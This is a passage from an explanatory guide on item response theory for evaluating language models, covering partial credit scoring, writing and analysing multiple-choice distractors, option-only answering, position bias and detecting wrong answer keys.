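This matters for scales with uneven points, such as the 0, 1, 6 and 7 of IMO-ProofBench. Using those points as scores in the PCM would make the jump from "partial" to "almost" five times as discriminating as the jump from "incorrect" to "partial". The course notes avoid this by distinguishing codes, which only label the levels, from scores, which weight them. An evaluator could code the four levels as 0, 1, 2 and 3 to fit the model and still report the olympiad points.

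With enough respondents, a more flexible model can estimate the weights from the data. The notes use data from about 5,000 students in PISA 2018, an international school survey, who rated how well informed they were about seven global issues. The seven items were about equally difficult, but the estimated weight of the top answer ranged from 4.0 for climate change to 7.7 for hunger and malnutrition. The PCM scores every top answer as 3. Giving all the items the same maximum lowered reliability only slightly, from 0.88 with estimated weights to 0.86 with the PCM.

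A statistical weight also cannot replace judgment about what an item measures. An item may separate language models sharply because some of them saw the answer in training, in which case it should be worth fewer marks.

### What right/wrong marks lose

Item information measures how precisely an item estimates ability, and it varies with the ability in question. The standard error of an estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. In the PCM, an item's information is the variance of its score among respondents of the same ability. This table uses the coat problem's thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5, and counts only 3 points as right:

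| Ability | Information from scores of 0 to 3 | Information from right/wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Collapsing the scores into right/wrong marks removes almost no information about strong respondents, who nearly always get 2 or 3 points, because the marks still distinguish those two scores. But it removes nearly all the information about weak respondents, who rarely get full marks, because every lower score is marked wrong. With 20 such items, the standard error at an ability of −1 would be 0.30 from partial credit and 0.88 from right/wrong marks. Counting any score above 0 as right would reverse the pattern, giving information of 0.41 per item at an ability of −1 and almost none at 3.

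Partial credit does not always change the results much. In *Examining How Using Dichotomous and Partial Credit Scoring Models...*, May, Koskey and colleagues (2023) scored the same sixth-grade mathematics test with and without partial credit. The two sets of results were strongly correlated, with similarly good psychometric findings and similar demographic patterns. They concluded that either method would suit the test.

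Right/wrong marks are therefore a reasonable choice when the items suit the respondents and detailed grading would take too long. But they can measure a group's weakest members poorly even when the correlation across the whole group is strong. Partial credit should help most on a benchmark so hard that few models solve any item completely. It could then separate models that make real progress from models that make none, when right/wrong marks would give both zero.

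### When respondents get full marks

Partial credit doesn't help measure the ability of respondents who get full marks on every item. A higher value of θ always makes that result more probable, so the PCM gives no finite estimate of their ability. Software can give an estimate by assuming a distribution of abilities in advance, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

The International Mathematical Olympiad has reached this point for language models. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, a July AFP article in The Standard, reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced their systems had scored 100 per cent on the 2026 problems. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to four other leading models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. Two years earlier, Google's system had solved four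 of the six problems.

The olympiad can still separate most human contestants, but it cannot rank these six systems because none of them lost any points. A more detailed rubric wouldn't change that unless it measured something beyond a complete proof. In the coat example, one item's information falls from 0.66 at an ability of 0.5 to 0.03 at an ability of 5.

*State of the psychometric methods* points out that a chart placing the respondents' abilities beside the items' thresholds clearly shows any mismatch between them. If the best models are above every threshold, the benchmark needs harder items. The psychiatric scale had the opposite problem. Most patients were between about −1 and 1 and the thresholds were between about 0 and 3, so many of the scale's levels described symptoms more severe than most of the patients had.

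### Choosing rubric criteria by their information

An evaluator can also use information to decide which criteria to keep. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion in a set of rubrics as a right/wrong item and each AI system as a respondent. It removes criteria on which judges often disagree, fits a two-parameter model to the rest, and builds a smaller set by repeatedly adding the criterion that contributes the most new information. This favours criteria that cover parts of the ability range where the set is still weak.

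The clearest benefit was a shorter rubric. On decision-support tasks in finance, the team ranked 15 systems and compared each ranking with one based on a separate half of the criteria. Their method needed 49 criteria to reach a correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. On tasks that involved reasoning from evidence, it needed 28 instead of 51. Most of this reduction came from choosing criteria by how informative they were. The more elaborate selection was only slightly better than taking the most informative criteria on these two sets, and not clearly better on the other four.

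The method also gives little support for estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion. Standard comparisons favored a model with equal discrimination on five of the six sets and gave conflicting results on the last. Most sets had only 6 or 15 systems, which may have been too few to detect real differences.

Removing the criteria that judges disagreed on raised agreement with human labels on legal tasks from 0.604 to 0.743, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Part of the increase may come from dropping criteria that were hard to grade. On the financial decision tasks, the same filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. Judges who agree with each other can still be too lenient. On the legal tasks, they marked 56 to 63 per cent of criteria as met, while the human experts marked 47 per cent.

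Chen and colleagues also varied the weights by type of task. For financial decisions, for example, they counted criteria about actionable advice five times. The weighted and unweighted scores had the same correlation, 0.88, with a human ranking of the financial systems.

All these results come from right/wrong criteria. For criteria with several levels, the team proposes the graded response model, arguing that an item with four well-separated levels can carry up to three times the total information of a right/wrong item with the same discrimination. They mention a "mixed" check of this model in the main text, but explain in an appendix that the benchmarks contain no graded responses and that this part of the method is a specification for future evaluation. They say the same of their proposal to choose safety criteria by the expected cost of missed violations, because the benchmarks include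 no costs.

Graded criteria have a limited advantage even in theory. Three independent right/wrong criteria with the same discrimination carry as much total information as one four-level criterion at its best. The four-level criterion would reduce the judge's work from three decisions to one, but this helps only if the judge can tell the four levels apart.

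## Writing wrong options that each match a known error

A multiple-choice item can reveal something about a respondent's reasoning without a grader, provided each distractor matches a different error.

Many distractors don't match any error. Test writers can produce one quickly by altering the key, for instance by changing its sign, but choosing it doesn't reveal any particular mistake. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with distractors that follow from a faulty procedure. A student who forgets to invert the divisor in 1/3 ÷ 1/2 will get 1/6, so someone who chooses 1/6 may well have made that mistake. According to repair theory, such errors are predictable because students who get stuck in a procedure patch it with a step that seems reasonable, and many of them choose the same patch.

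The errors should come from real respondents, not from the writer's imagination. In the late 1990s Sadler, in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, proposed building multiple-choice tests on detailed studies of small groups of children, so that researchers could find out how common the same ideas were among learners in general. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the question without options to respondents like those the test is for, and collect their wrong answers and working.
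2. Group the answers by cause. Grouping them by value isn't enough, because two different mistakes can lead to the same number.
3. Write one option for each common cause, using the answer that the faulty procedure gives on this item.
4. Try the item on new respondents, and ask some of them to explain their choices. An error may have been common in the first group by chance, and people may pick an option for a reason the writer didn't foresee.

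A slip such as 192 − 48 = 154 gets no option unless many respondents make it.

### A worked item

The coat problem needs new numbers before it can become a multiple-choice item. With a price of £240 and cuts of 20 and 25 per cent, the lucky response's false rule leads to the key. A £250 coat with cuts of 20 and 30 per cent avoids this:

| Option | Procedure | Working |
|---|---|---|
| £140 (key) | Takes the second cut from the reduced price | 250 − 50 = 200; 200 − 60 = 140 |
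| £125 | Adds the percentages | 20 + 30 = 50% off |
| £150 | Assumes the cuts overlap by their difference | 50 − 10 = 40% off |
| £175 | Replaces the first cut with the second | 30% off 250 |

These errors are only illustrations, and a real item would use the ones that respondents make most often.

The starting price can also reveal the key. For a £200 coat, the options would be £112, £100, £120 and £140, and only the key, £112, isn't a multiple of 10.

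Some errors lead to the same wrong answer whatever numbers the question uses. For example, taking both discounts from the original price always gives the same result as adding the percentages, so a grader can only tell which error a respondent made by reading the working.

### Whether a distractor works

A distractor does its job if enough respondents choose it and they tend to be the weaker ones. Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018), in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, require at least 5 per cent of respondents to choose it, and a negative correlation between choosing it and the total test score. They give this example:

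| Distractor | Share choosing it | Correlation with total score | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | −0.22 | Yes |
| B | 12% | 0.05 | No |
| C | 3% | −0.20 | No |

They also try a second test, which compares respondents who chose a distractor with only those who chose the key. On that test B's correlation is −0.15, so B works as a distractor. The second test seems fairer to distractors that match a sophisticated error. Respondents who choose £150 at least know that the cuts overlap, so they could score above average and still score lower than those who choose £140.

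Testa and colleagues applied both tests to 635 distractors from a statistics exam taken by 848 psychology students in Turin. The first test was passed by 68.5 per cent of the distractors and the second by 73.2 per cent. Most of the failures were distractors that too few students chose, which made up 25.4 per cent of all distractors. On average, 77 per cent of distractors worked in items that asked students to apply a method, against 65 per cent in items that asked them to recall a fact. This fits the idea that procedures produce more predictable errors, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for difficulty and other features of the items. The 236 multiple-choice mathematics problems in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, also include distractors that students rarely chose.

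The 5 per cent rule assumes a large group of respondents. In a comparison of 17 language models, each model accounts for 5.9 per cent of the responses to a question, so one model's choice exceeds the threshold.

### Partial credit from the choice of options

In most multiple-choice tests, all the distractors score zero. In *Diagnostic assessment with ordered multiple-choice items*, Briggs, Alonzo and colleagues (2006) instead link every option to a level in a model of how students' understanding develops. They aim to learn more from each answer than an ordinary item allows, while keeping the speed and reliability of multiple choice.

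The coat options could form such an item. Respondents who choose £175 use only one cut, those who choose £125 use both but ignore the overlap, and those who choose £150 recognise the overlap but get its size wrong. Scoring these options 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and the key 3, would suit the partial credit model. This order is a hypothesis that the evaluator should check against the average ability of the respondents who choose each option.

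Test data can also show an order among misconceptions that the item writers didn't plan. Herrmann-Abell and DeBoer (2011), in *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling*, gave 91 chemistry items to 13,360 students from middle school to college. On some items, the misconceptions became less common one after another as overall performance rose. One distractor's curve, which plots how often students at each ability level chose it, had an unusual shape that revealed a flaw in the item.

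Levels drawn from children's development may not suit language models, which don't learn percentages in the order that schools teach them. It seems safer to derive the order of the levels from the models' own answers.

Another way to give partial credit is to let respondents select several options. Suppose an item asks which expressions give the final price of the £250 coat: (A) 250 × 0.8 × 0.7, (B) 250 × 0.5, (C) 250 × 0.56 or (D) 250 × 0.6. A and C are correct. Three common scoring rules give quite different results:

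| Selected | All or nothing | Half a point per correct selection, zero if more than two selected | Quarter of a point per option treated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last rule gives half marks to a respondent who selects everything. The middle rule prevents that, but it gives the same score to A alone, which is incomplete, and to A with B, which is contradictory because the two expressions give different prices.

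*Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items* (Smith, Abdulkader and colleagues) reports that no rule for scoring these items has become standard. In the paper's method, experts decide which combinations of options deserve any credit, and an analysis of students' responses to the whole test determines how much. The method improved the statistical properties of the multiple-response items on a physics test used at six US universities.

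A language model may also score low because it failed to follow instructions. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports that some models selected one option when the question required two. An evaluator should count such answers separately, because partial credit would treat them as partial knowledge.

### Who should write distractors for models

Writing distractors by hand is slow, but language models can help. Zengaffinen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write three distractors for each of 429 school mathematics problems that already had three written by experts. When the models reasoned before answering, they reproduced 52 per cent of the experts' distractors. Giving DeepSeek the correct answer raised its share to 56 per cent.

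The models struggled most with finding the right answer and choosing among possible errors. When the researchers described a specific error, DeepSeek produced an answer consistent with it 92 per cent of the time. But on 30 problems where the models had matched few of the experts' distractors, they had considered and rejected about one plausible distractor per problem. The match rate also understates their ability, because an error description often fits more than one wrong answer and the experts listed only some of them.

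Other evidence also indicates that models are poor judges of what students find tempting. Four models in *FoundationalASSIST* correctly identified the distractor chosen by the most students in 35.5 to 47.9 per cent of cases, against 35.8 per cent by chance. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of Portuguese schoolchildren's reading comprehension, human-written distractors engaged the pupils more than model-written ones.

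When the respondents are models, the result can reverse. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested models on short videos of young children with caregivers. Some questions were about how one person responded to another's action. Each of these had one distractor written by a human annotator and two generated by Qwen3-VL-32B. Across 896 questions, 17 models made 7,645 errors. The human-written distractor drew 22.1 per cent of these errors, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected if the models had chosen evenly among the distractors. Each generated distractor drew about 39.0 per cent.

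Models therefore chose the generated distractors more often, perhaps because some were defensible answers. Defensible distractors probably don't explain most of the errors, since human experts answered 94 per cent of a sample of these questions correctly. Models related to the generator did not avoid its distractors either. But an option that models often choose doesn't necessarily match a known error, and Huynh and colleagues did not link the generated options to specific mistakes.

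Distractors meant to diagnose models should be based on errors in models' own free-form answers. A model can work out the wrong answer each error would produce on a new item, and a person should check the result. Using several models to invent distractors adds less variety than it might seem to, because *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' distractors resemble one another and differ from human-written ones.

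### Answering from the options alone

Even carefully written options can give away the key. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from 11,990 four-option items in the exam for Ukrainian judges. The model saw each item's options in eight random orders and chose the key 38.3 per cent of the time. Distractors in such exams are often statements of law that sound wrong even without the question, because they name the wrong authority or deadline.

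Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4 per cent, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 per cent without seeing the questions, so filtering against Haiku had not protected the test from a stronger model.

A model's raw score from the options alone can mislead because it may reflect a preference for certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 per cent on the filtered items, apparently better than guessing, but it answered A 92 per cent of the time, and A was the key on 29 per cent of items. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score each model's position preference would earn by itself. After this correction, only four of 18 models exceeded chance by more than about 3 percentage points, led by GPT-5.6 at 26.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24.0.

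Model-written distractors may make the problem worse. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with four options per item, where chance is 25 per cent. It scored 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had helped expand the items to ten options and chance is only 10 per cent. Ovcharov's comparison of human-written and model-written distractors also suggested that model-written ones are worse, but it was too small to be conclusive.

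In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that reasoning models shown only the options sometimes infer the missing question. Distractors built from errors could make this easier, since they all come from the same numbers. Inferring the question takes real skill, but the item is meant to test a different one.

Options that only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", avoid giving away the answer. On a Swiss law benchmark that uses this format, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8 per cent from the options alone. The format doesn't suit every item, so evaluators should also run their strongest models without the questions and publish the corrected scores.

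### Answering without options

The more direct remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, the respondent answers freely and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the key. Chandak and colleagues measured how well answer matching and multiple choice each agreed with a rule-based check of free-form mathematics answers, using a statistic similar to kappa. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a matcher of only 1.7 billion parameters. Multiple choice scored 0.26 on the same questions, mostly because the respondent picked the key for problems it could not solve without the options.

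Models usually score lower when the answer options are removed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average for 11 models dropped from 66 to 51 per cent in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to about 70 per cent, but the same models still did better. Chandak and colleagues did find changes in ranking, so even an evaluator who only needs to rank models can't assume that the format makes no difference.

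Options can also mislead a respondent who knows the answer. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of audio comprehension, five models answered the same items with and without options. In 19 per cent of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6 per cent it was right only without them. All five models answered one item correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options.

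The main drawback of free-form answering is that many existing questions don't work without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they examined because those questions were too vague or had several right answers.

The coat problem doesn't have this difficulty, and its list of errors is still useful without the options. A program can compare each free-form answer with £125, £150 and £175 as well as £140. An unprompted £125 is better evidence of adding percentages than a £125 chosen from four options, and errors that the writer didn't foresee will show up too. Slips also stay visible, whereas with options, a model whose answer isn't listed often tries again. Verbal answers are harder because a judge would have to match each wrong answer to an error, and Chandak and colleagues only tested matching answers to the key.

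## Analysing which wrong option is chosen

The coat item in the previous section has a distractor for each of three errors: £150 for getting the size of the overlap wrong, £125 for adding the percentages, and £175 for using only the second cut. Simple counts of the responses show how well these distractors work.

Suppose 300 respondents take a 40-point test that includes the item. The evaluator sorts them by total score into three groups of 100, with average scores of 10, 20 and 30:

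| Option | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third | Share of all | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £140 (key) | 20 | 40 | 75 | 45% | 24 |
| £150 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 25% | 20 |
| £125 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 22% | 15 |
| £175 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 8% | 12 |

The last column is calculated as if everyone in a third had that third's average score. It puts the options in the order the errors suggest, with £150 as the best wrong answer and £175 as the worst.

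The respondents who chose £150 have the same average score as the whole group, so choosing it doesn't correlate with the total score, and the option fails the first of Testa and colleagues' two tests. It is still informative, because the middle third chose it much more often than the top or bottom third.

The total score should leave out the item under study, since anyone who picks the correct option gains a point from it. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists item–rest statistics, which exclude the item in this way, among the standard checks on an item.

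### Shuffling the options

These counts are only useful if respondents choose options for their content, but an option's position often affects a language model's choice too. The small Llama model in Ovcharov's study, for example, nearly always answered A.

Suppose a model guesses the price of the coat, but is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to choose option A as any other option. It will choose A with probability 0.48 and each of the other three with probability 0.17. If £125 is always option A, these guesses will look like the mistake of adding percentages.

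The evaluator can correct for this by asking the question four times and moving every option along one place each time, so that each price appears once in each position. The same model then chooses each price a quarter of the time. The evaluator has to record the price chosen, but the letter is also worth recording because the totals for each letter show the size of the bias. Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting before the evaluator can move them.

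Rotation requires running each item once for every option. Giving each model a single random order per item requires only one run. This balances the positions across many models and items, but leaves more noise in any one answer.

### Finding wrong keys

If strong respondents prefer a distractor, that is a good reason to check the answer key. If the key for the coat item said £150 by mistake, the table would show the share choosing the "correct" answer rising from 20 to 35 per cent and then falling back to 20, while 75 per cent of the strongest respondents chose £140, a supposed distractor.

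A crude version of this check can be enough for a small test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had wrong answer keys. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

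Correlations between items can reveal wrong answer keys that some models happen to match. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if the Rasch model holds, success on one item should correlate positively with success on the others. An item that correlates negatively with the others is more likely to be invalid.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are ordinary multiple choice. In the other four, the task is to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, so the "key" is the response labelled best.

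They used a four-parameter model of the probability that a respondent chooses the key:

$$P(\text{key}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{\exp[a(\theta-b)]}{1+\exp[a(\theta-b)]}$$

The new parameters are the floor *c* and the ceiling *d*, the probabilities that a very weak model and a very strong one, respectively, choose the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the probability of choosing the key falls as ability rises. They flagged the items that this version fitted better and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

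This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then compared the arguments that strong models had given for and against each item's answer key. It judged 81 per cent of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, against 3 per cent of the unflagged items. Leaving aside matters of taste, 95 per cent of the top 200 were mislabelled.

Some of the faults came from mechanical labelling rules, which can rank a response that meets a surface requirement above one that answers the question. Others were errors copied from older benchmarks into newer ones. A third group involved items with no single best answer. For example, both responses to one geometry item correctly gave an angle of 37 degrees and differed mainly in layout.

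The 95 per cent figure is mostly evidence about the preference benchmarks. Only 32 of the 874 flagged items came from the three multiple-choice benchmarks, which supplied 6,376 of the items. The figure also depends on GPT-5.4's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 may make similar mistakes to the strong models whose answers led to the items being flagged. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias that the models share.

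A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, did almost as well, with 91.5 per cent of its top 200 mislabelled. The more elaborate method's advantage also shrinks with fewer models. The share of mislabelled questions in its top 100 fell from 98 per cent with all 114 models to 90 per cent with 29 and 71 per cent with 7.

Neither method can distinguish a wrong key from a very good distractor. Six of the flagged items came from GPQA Diamond, whose keys two independent experts had confirmed. Weak models seem to guess on these items, while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. A person therefore has to check each flagged item before anyone changes its key. The statistical method also can't assess items on which every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel manually examined 27 items on which every model disagreed with the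 key.

A model that agrees with confirmed wrong keys may have seen the benchmark in training. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78 per cent of the suspect keys, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Land and Bikel can't tell whether the higher agreement came from accidental exposure to the labels or from tuning towards the benchmark.

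### A curve for every option

Splitting respondents into thirds is a rough way to see how choices change with ability. Bock's nominal response model (NRM) gives every option a smooth curve instead:

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(a_k\theta + c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j\theta + c_j)}$$

Here *a*ₖ is the option's slope, which controls how its appeal changes with ability, and *c*ₖ is its appeal at an ability of 0. Adding the same number to every slope, or to every *c*ₖ, doesn't change the probabilities, so each set is usually made to sum to zero.

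Suppose the coat options have these values:

| Option | *a* | *c* | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £140 (key) | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| £150 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| £125 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| £175 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 | <0.01 |

The four columns on the right are probabilities. For example, at an ability of 0 the exponentials are 1, 1.65, 1.35 and 0.45, which add up to 4.45, so the probability of £150 is 1.65 divided by 4.45, or 0.37.

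The £150 curve rises and then falls. An option becomes more popular as ability rises if its slope is above the average slope of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. At low ability most respondents choose options with negative slopes, so the £150 option's slope of 0.5 is above the average. At higher abilities more respondents choose the key, which raises the average. The average passes 0.5 at an ability of about 0.85, where the £150 curve peaks. A curve with this shape indicates partial knowledge, in which respondents know too much to choose £125 but not enough to choose £140. It doesn't prove that they made the error the question's writer had in mind.

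The partial credit model (PCM) is a special case of the nominal response model (NRM) in which the slopes are fixed at 0, 1, 2 and so on. An evaluator who uses the PCM has to decide the order of the options in advance, whereas the NRM estimates the order from the responses.

The NRM can also be fitted without the answer key. In *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024) fitted it this way to students' answers to a 47-item physics test. The correct option had the largest slope on every item in every data set. The key needs checking when the option with the largest slope isn't the one marked correct.

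This takes a lot of data. Smith and colleagues recommend about 20 respondents for every option on the test, which came to 7,220 respondents for the 361 options on their test.

### Solving first and choosing second

The NRM treats all the options as competing at once, but a respondent who works out £140 before looking at the options never seriously considers the others. *Same Test, Better Scores* describes the same process in pattern-completion puzzles, where people who find the rule pick the right piece directly and only the rest compare the options.

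Nested logit models, which Suh and Bolt introduced in 2010, split the response into these two stages. A right/wrong model, such as the two-parameter model, gives the probability of solving the item. The NRM then divides the remaining probability among the distractors:

$$P(\text{distractor } k) = [1-P(\text{correct})]\,\frac{\exp(a_k\theta+c_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(a_j\theta+c_j)}$$

The sum now covers only the distractors. If they all have the same slope, ability cancels out of the fraction, and knowing which wrong option someone chose adds nothing to the estimate of their ability. *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests* (Haberman, Liu and Lee, 2019) compares this simpler case with two other models on an international language exam. The simpler case is a useful baseline because, if it predicts new responses as well as the full model, right/wrong marks are enough for estimating ability.

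The gain from modelling which wrong option is chosen depends on the length of the test. Liu, Wang and Xin (2017), in *An investigation of enhancement of ability evaluation by using a nested logit*, simulated respondents with known abilities whose answers followed the nominal response model (NRM). With 1,000 respondents and 10 items, the average error in estimated ability was 0.32 using a nested logit model and 0.40 using right/wrong marks. With 50 items, the nested logit model's error was larger, at 0.24 compared with 0.21.

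Liu and colleagues attribute the larger error on longer tests to the number of parameters, which requires more respondents. But the errors were almost the same with 4,000 respondents, so the cause may instead be that the nested model was wrong for these data. When they generated the answers from ordered options, the nested model still had lower error at every test length. It also provided more information about weak respondents than strong ones, since weak respondents choose more distractors.

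### Turning slopes into partial credit

Researchers can also use slopes to set partial credit, which the item's author would otherwise assign by judgement. In 2019, physics education researchers did this for the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question test of Newtonian mechanics, using answers that 19,745 university students gave at the end of their course.

They fitted a nested logit model and rescaled each question's slopes so that the lowest became 0 and the key's became 1. In the coat example, slopes of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 would become scores of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The nested model doesn't give the key a comparable slope, so they fitted it again with the worst option marked as correct and used the gap between the key and the best distractor.

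The scores measure how close an answer is to the thinking of strong students, not how close it is to the truth. One question asks about the forces on a lift that a cable is raising at constant speed. The correct answer is that the upward pull equals the weight. Students who said the pull was greater got 0.62, while those who said it was smaller got 0. The two answers are equally wrong in Newton's theory, because either would make the lift accelerate. But the first fits the belief that a moving object needs a force in its direction of motion, which many students hold on their way to the correct view.

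With partial credit, every student's total went up or stayed the same, and the weakest students gained the most. The average improvement over the course, measured as a share of the points still available at the start, barely changed, so partial credit made little difference to conclusions about how much a class had learned.

Partial credit scoring was more useful for finding faulty questions. A distractor earns nearly full marks when the students who choose it are almost as strong as those who choose the correct answer. On a question about the forces on a chair at rest, students got 0.98 for choosing an option that added a downward force from the air to the two correct forces. The researchers suspected that the question was testing something outside Newtonian mechanics.

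These scores may not carry over to other respondents. Smith and colleagues compared two large groups of students and found that the ranking of the wrong options differed on most items. On seven items, the most popular wrong answer was the best distractor in one group and the worst, or joint worst, in the other. The rankings differed even though the test and many of the students' courses were similar, so applying students' scores to language models would be risky.

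### Applying the NRM to language models

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted an option-level model to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. The smallest language model had 70 million parameters, and the set included recent systems such as DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Each item had between 2 and 10 options.

For each item, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option letter as the first token (piece of text) of its answer. These probabilities are more informative than a single choice. A model that gives £140 a probability of 0.51 and £150 a probability of 0.49 is much less sure than one that is certain of £140, even though both would answer correctly.

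Probabilities also bring in differences that have nothing to do with knowledge, so Fei and colleagues added three features to the NRM.

The first, sharpness, accounts for differences in confidence between models. It is a number specific to each model that multiplies everything inside the exponential, so a high value concentrates probability on the most likely options without changing their order. In the coat example, a model with an ability of 2 chooses the key with probability 0.59. Doubling its sharpness raises this to 0.73, which is almost what the ordinary NRM predicts for an ability of 3. Without the sharpness term, the NRM would therefore overestimate the ability of a model that is only more confident.

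A second set of parameters records how much each model favours each position. With sharpness *s* and position preference *δ*ₖ, the quantity inside the exponential becomes

$$u_k = s\,(a_k\theta + c_k + \delta_k)$$

Estimating these preferences takes less computation than rotating the options, but it works best for preferences that differ between models. If every model favours A by the same amount, that bias can end up in the estimate of *c* for whichever option is in position A. Shuffling is therefore safer for measuring how attractive a particular distractor is.

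The last addition deals with guessing. When an item is much too hard for a model, the model may fall back on a habit, such as choosing C. Fei and colleagues give each model its own fallback preferences, *ρ*ₖ, and a weight, *G*, that moves from 0 towards 1 as the item becomes harder relative to the model's ability:

$$P(k) \propto \exp[(1-G)\,u_k + G\rho_k]$$

This also corrects the ordinary NRM's odd prediction that, as ability falls, respondents increasingly choose the option with the lowest slope. Very weak respondents are more likely to guess than to agree on one option.

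On held-out responses, the model correctly predicted the option a language model favoured 70.7 per cent of the time, against 67.0 per cent for the ordinary NRM fitted to single choices and 64.3 per cent for the best right/wrong model. Removing any one of the three additions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, but removing all three lowered it to 65.7 per cent. The additions seem to overlap, so each can partly compensate for the loss of another.

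Fei and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with ratings from Arena.ai, a site where people choose between two models' answers to open-ended prompts. The rankings of 48 models had these correlations:

| Measure of ability | Rank correlation with Arena.ai |
|---|---|
| NRM with all three additions | 0.920 |
| Best right/wrong IRT model | 0.885 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.866 |
| Ordinary NRM, single choices | 0.831 |
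| Ordinary NRM, full probabilities | 0.766 |

The NRM, a method from human testing, did worse than simply counting correct answers, and more detailed data made it worse still. An evaluator who applies it to language models without changes could therefore get a poorer ranking than a simple count would give.

The full model's advantage is less certain than the table suggests, since it rests on only 48 models. Arena.ai ratings reflect style and helpfulness as well as reasoning, so a score that correlates more closely with them isn't necessarily a better measure of reasoning.

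### How much the wrong answers add

On average, knowing which option a model chose gave 101 per cent more information about its ability than knowing only whether the answer was right. Doubling the information reduces the standard error by about 30 per cent, as much as doubling the number of similar items would.

The coat example shows where the extra information comes from. In the NRM, an item's information is the variance of the options' slopes, weighted by their probabilities:

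| Ability | Information from right/wrong marks | Information from the option chosen | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 188% |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 128% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 50% |

Wrong answers add most for weak respondents, who give more of them.

Fei and colleagues also estimated ability from wrong answers alone. That ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking from all the data. This may slightly overstate the value of the distractors, because which items a model got wrong is also evidence of its ability. The ranking from right/wrong marks alone correlated at 0.979, so with more than 31,000 items the choice of distractor hardly affects the ranking.

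The benefit is larger for short tests. Using only the 41 most informative items, which made the test 770 times shorter, the full model produced a ranking that had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from all the items. About 92 per cent of pairs of models were therefore in the same order in both rankings.

García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives a reason to doubt such information figures. On real test data, two option-level models, the NRM and a more general version of it, appeared more informative than a right/wrong model, but simulations showed that this advantage was an artefact. He concluded that the NRM has the wrong structure for multiple-choice items, and that the general version helps only when some distractors are most popular among test-takers of middling ability, which he says is rare in real data.

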